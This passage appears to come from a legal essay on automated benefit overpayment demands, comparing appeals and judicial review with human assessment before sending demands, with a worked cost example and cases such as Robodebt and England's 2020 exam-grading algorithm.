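A full review can consider facts that the first decision left out. The two calls and the sister's illness happened before the demand, so they bear on whether it was right when the office sent it. Events after the demand may need a new application. In British social security appeals, for example, a tribunal can hear new evidence but cannot take account of circumstances that did not exist at the time of the decision. If the claimant lost her job a month after the demand, she might have to ask the office to reconsider instead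 of relying on the appeal.

A tribunal with power over the merits could itself find recovery unreasonable and cancel the demand. In judicial review, an English court would normally ask whether the office acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. If the office had fettered its discretion, ignored a relevant fact or failed to inquire, the court could quash the demand and send the case back. The office could then consider the sister's illness properly and still ask for the money, if that conclusion was reasonable.

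Judicial review is also poorly suited to disputes about software. The claimant must normally apply promptly and within three months, and may need an expert to explain the program. Courts seldom order the disclosure of documents or hear witnesses in judicial review. Sales argues that judges should be more willing to extend the deadline and allow expert evidence, and that the authority's duty to disclose the relevant facts candidly should begin before the claim is filed. These changes would help people who sue, but few people sue over a debt of this size.

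### Whether later review can replace judgment at the start

An appeal can cure an unfair first decision only for someone who appeals. This weakens the argument that an office with a good appeal process can skip the initial assessment, let a program send every demand, and leave anyone with unusual circumstances to ask for a person. English law does give that argument some support, because the Privy Council held in *Calvin v Carr* (1979) that a full and fair appeal can sometimes cure an unfair first decision.

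Suppose the program sends 6,000 demands, and in 120 cases a fact missing from the file makes recovery unreasonable. If one in ten people appeals and the reviewers make no mistakes, the office corrects 12 of those 120 demands. The other 108 people repay €2,400 each, or €259,200 in total. If officials instead asked all 6,000 people about their circumstances and considered the answers before sending any demands, but missed one in five of the 120 cases, they would protect 96 people. At €30 a case, this would cost €180,000, compared with €18,000 for reviewing the 600 appeals. The extra €162,000 would protect another 84 people, at about €1,930 each.

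With these numbers, a fallible assessment at the start protects more people than a perfect appeal that few people use. Appeals would protect as many people only if 80% of those with a decisive fact appealed. A very good letter might bring the response rate closer to that, particularly if it included a question about the telephone calls and let people reply without a formal appeal. Later review would also compare more favourably if people with strong cases appealed much more often than others. An office could test this by contacting a random sample of people who never replied.

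Individual appeals may not change the system either. Australian tribunal members were setting aside Robodebt demands as early as 2017, two years before the government conceded the *Amato* case. Sales points out that English courts have no formal process for grouping claims about the same algorithm, and suggests pilot cases or group litigation. A judge might hesitate to undo thousands of past decisions at once, and could give the authority time to fix its program.

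In 2020, English exam authorities used an algorithm to grade students who could not sit their exams because of the pandemic. Daly argues in *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice* that judicial review was unlikely to give them a meaningful remedy. A court would probably only have declared the grading unlawful, since quashing a grade would not have given the student a better one or a university place. Daly thought the students needed an appeal to people who could look at each unusual grade and substitute their own judgment. The government abandoned the algorithmic grades after a public outcry. Thousands of students had received their results on the same day and could compare them, whereas people with benefits debts are usually notified individually.

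Even if the office collects nothing until the appeal is over, the claimant's wait may get longer. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. They could also help a claimant who would never have written an appeal herself. But if more people appeal, an office that saved money by no longer having officials make the first assessment will need some of them back to hear the appeals.

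Later review is most useful when the office also applies what it learns to similar cases. If a tribunal cancels the overpaid claimant's debt because she reported the mistake twice, the office can search its telephone log for everyone else who rang before receiving a demand, and could then reopen their cases without waiting for them to appeal. Neither Article 22 nor Article 22C requires this, and an order in her case alone normally would not either.
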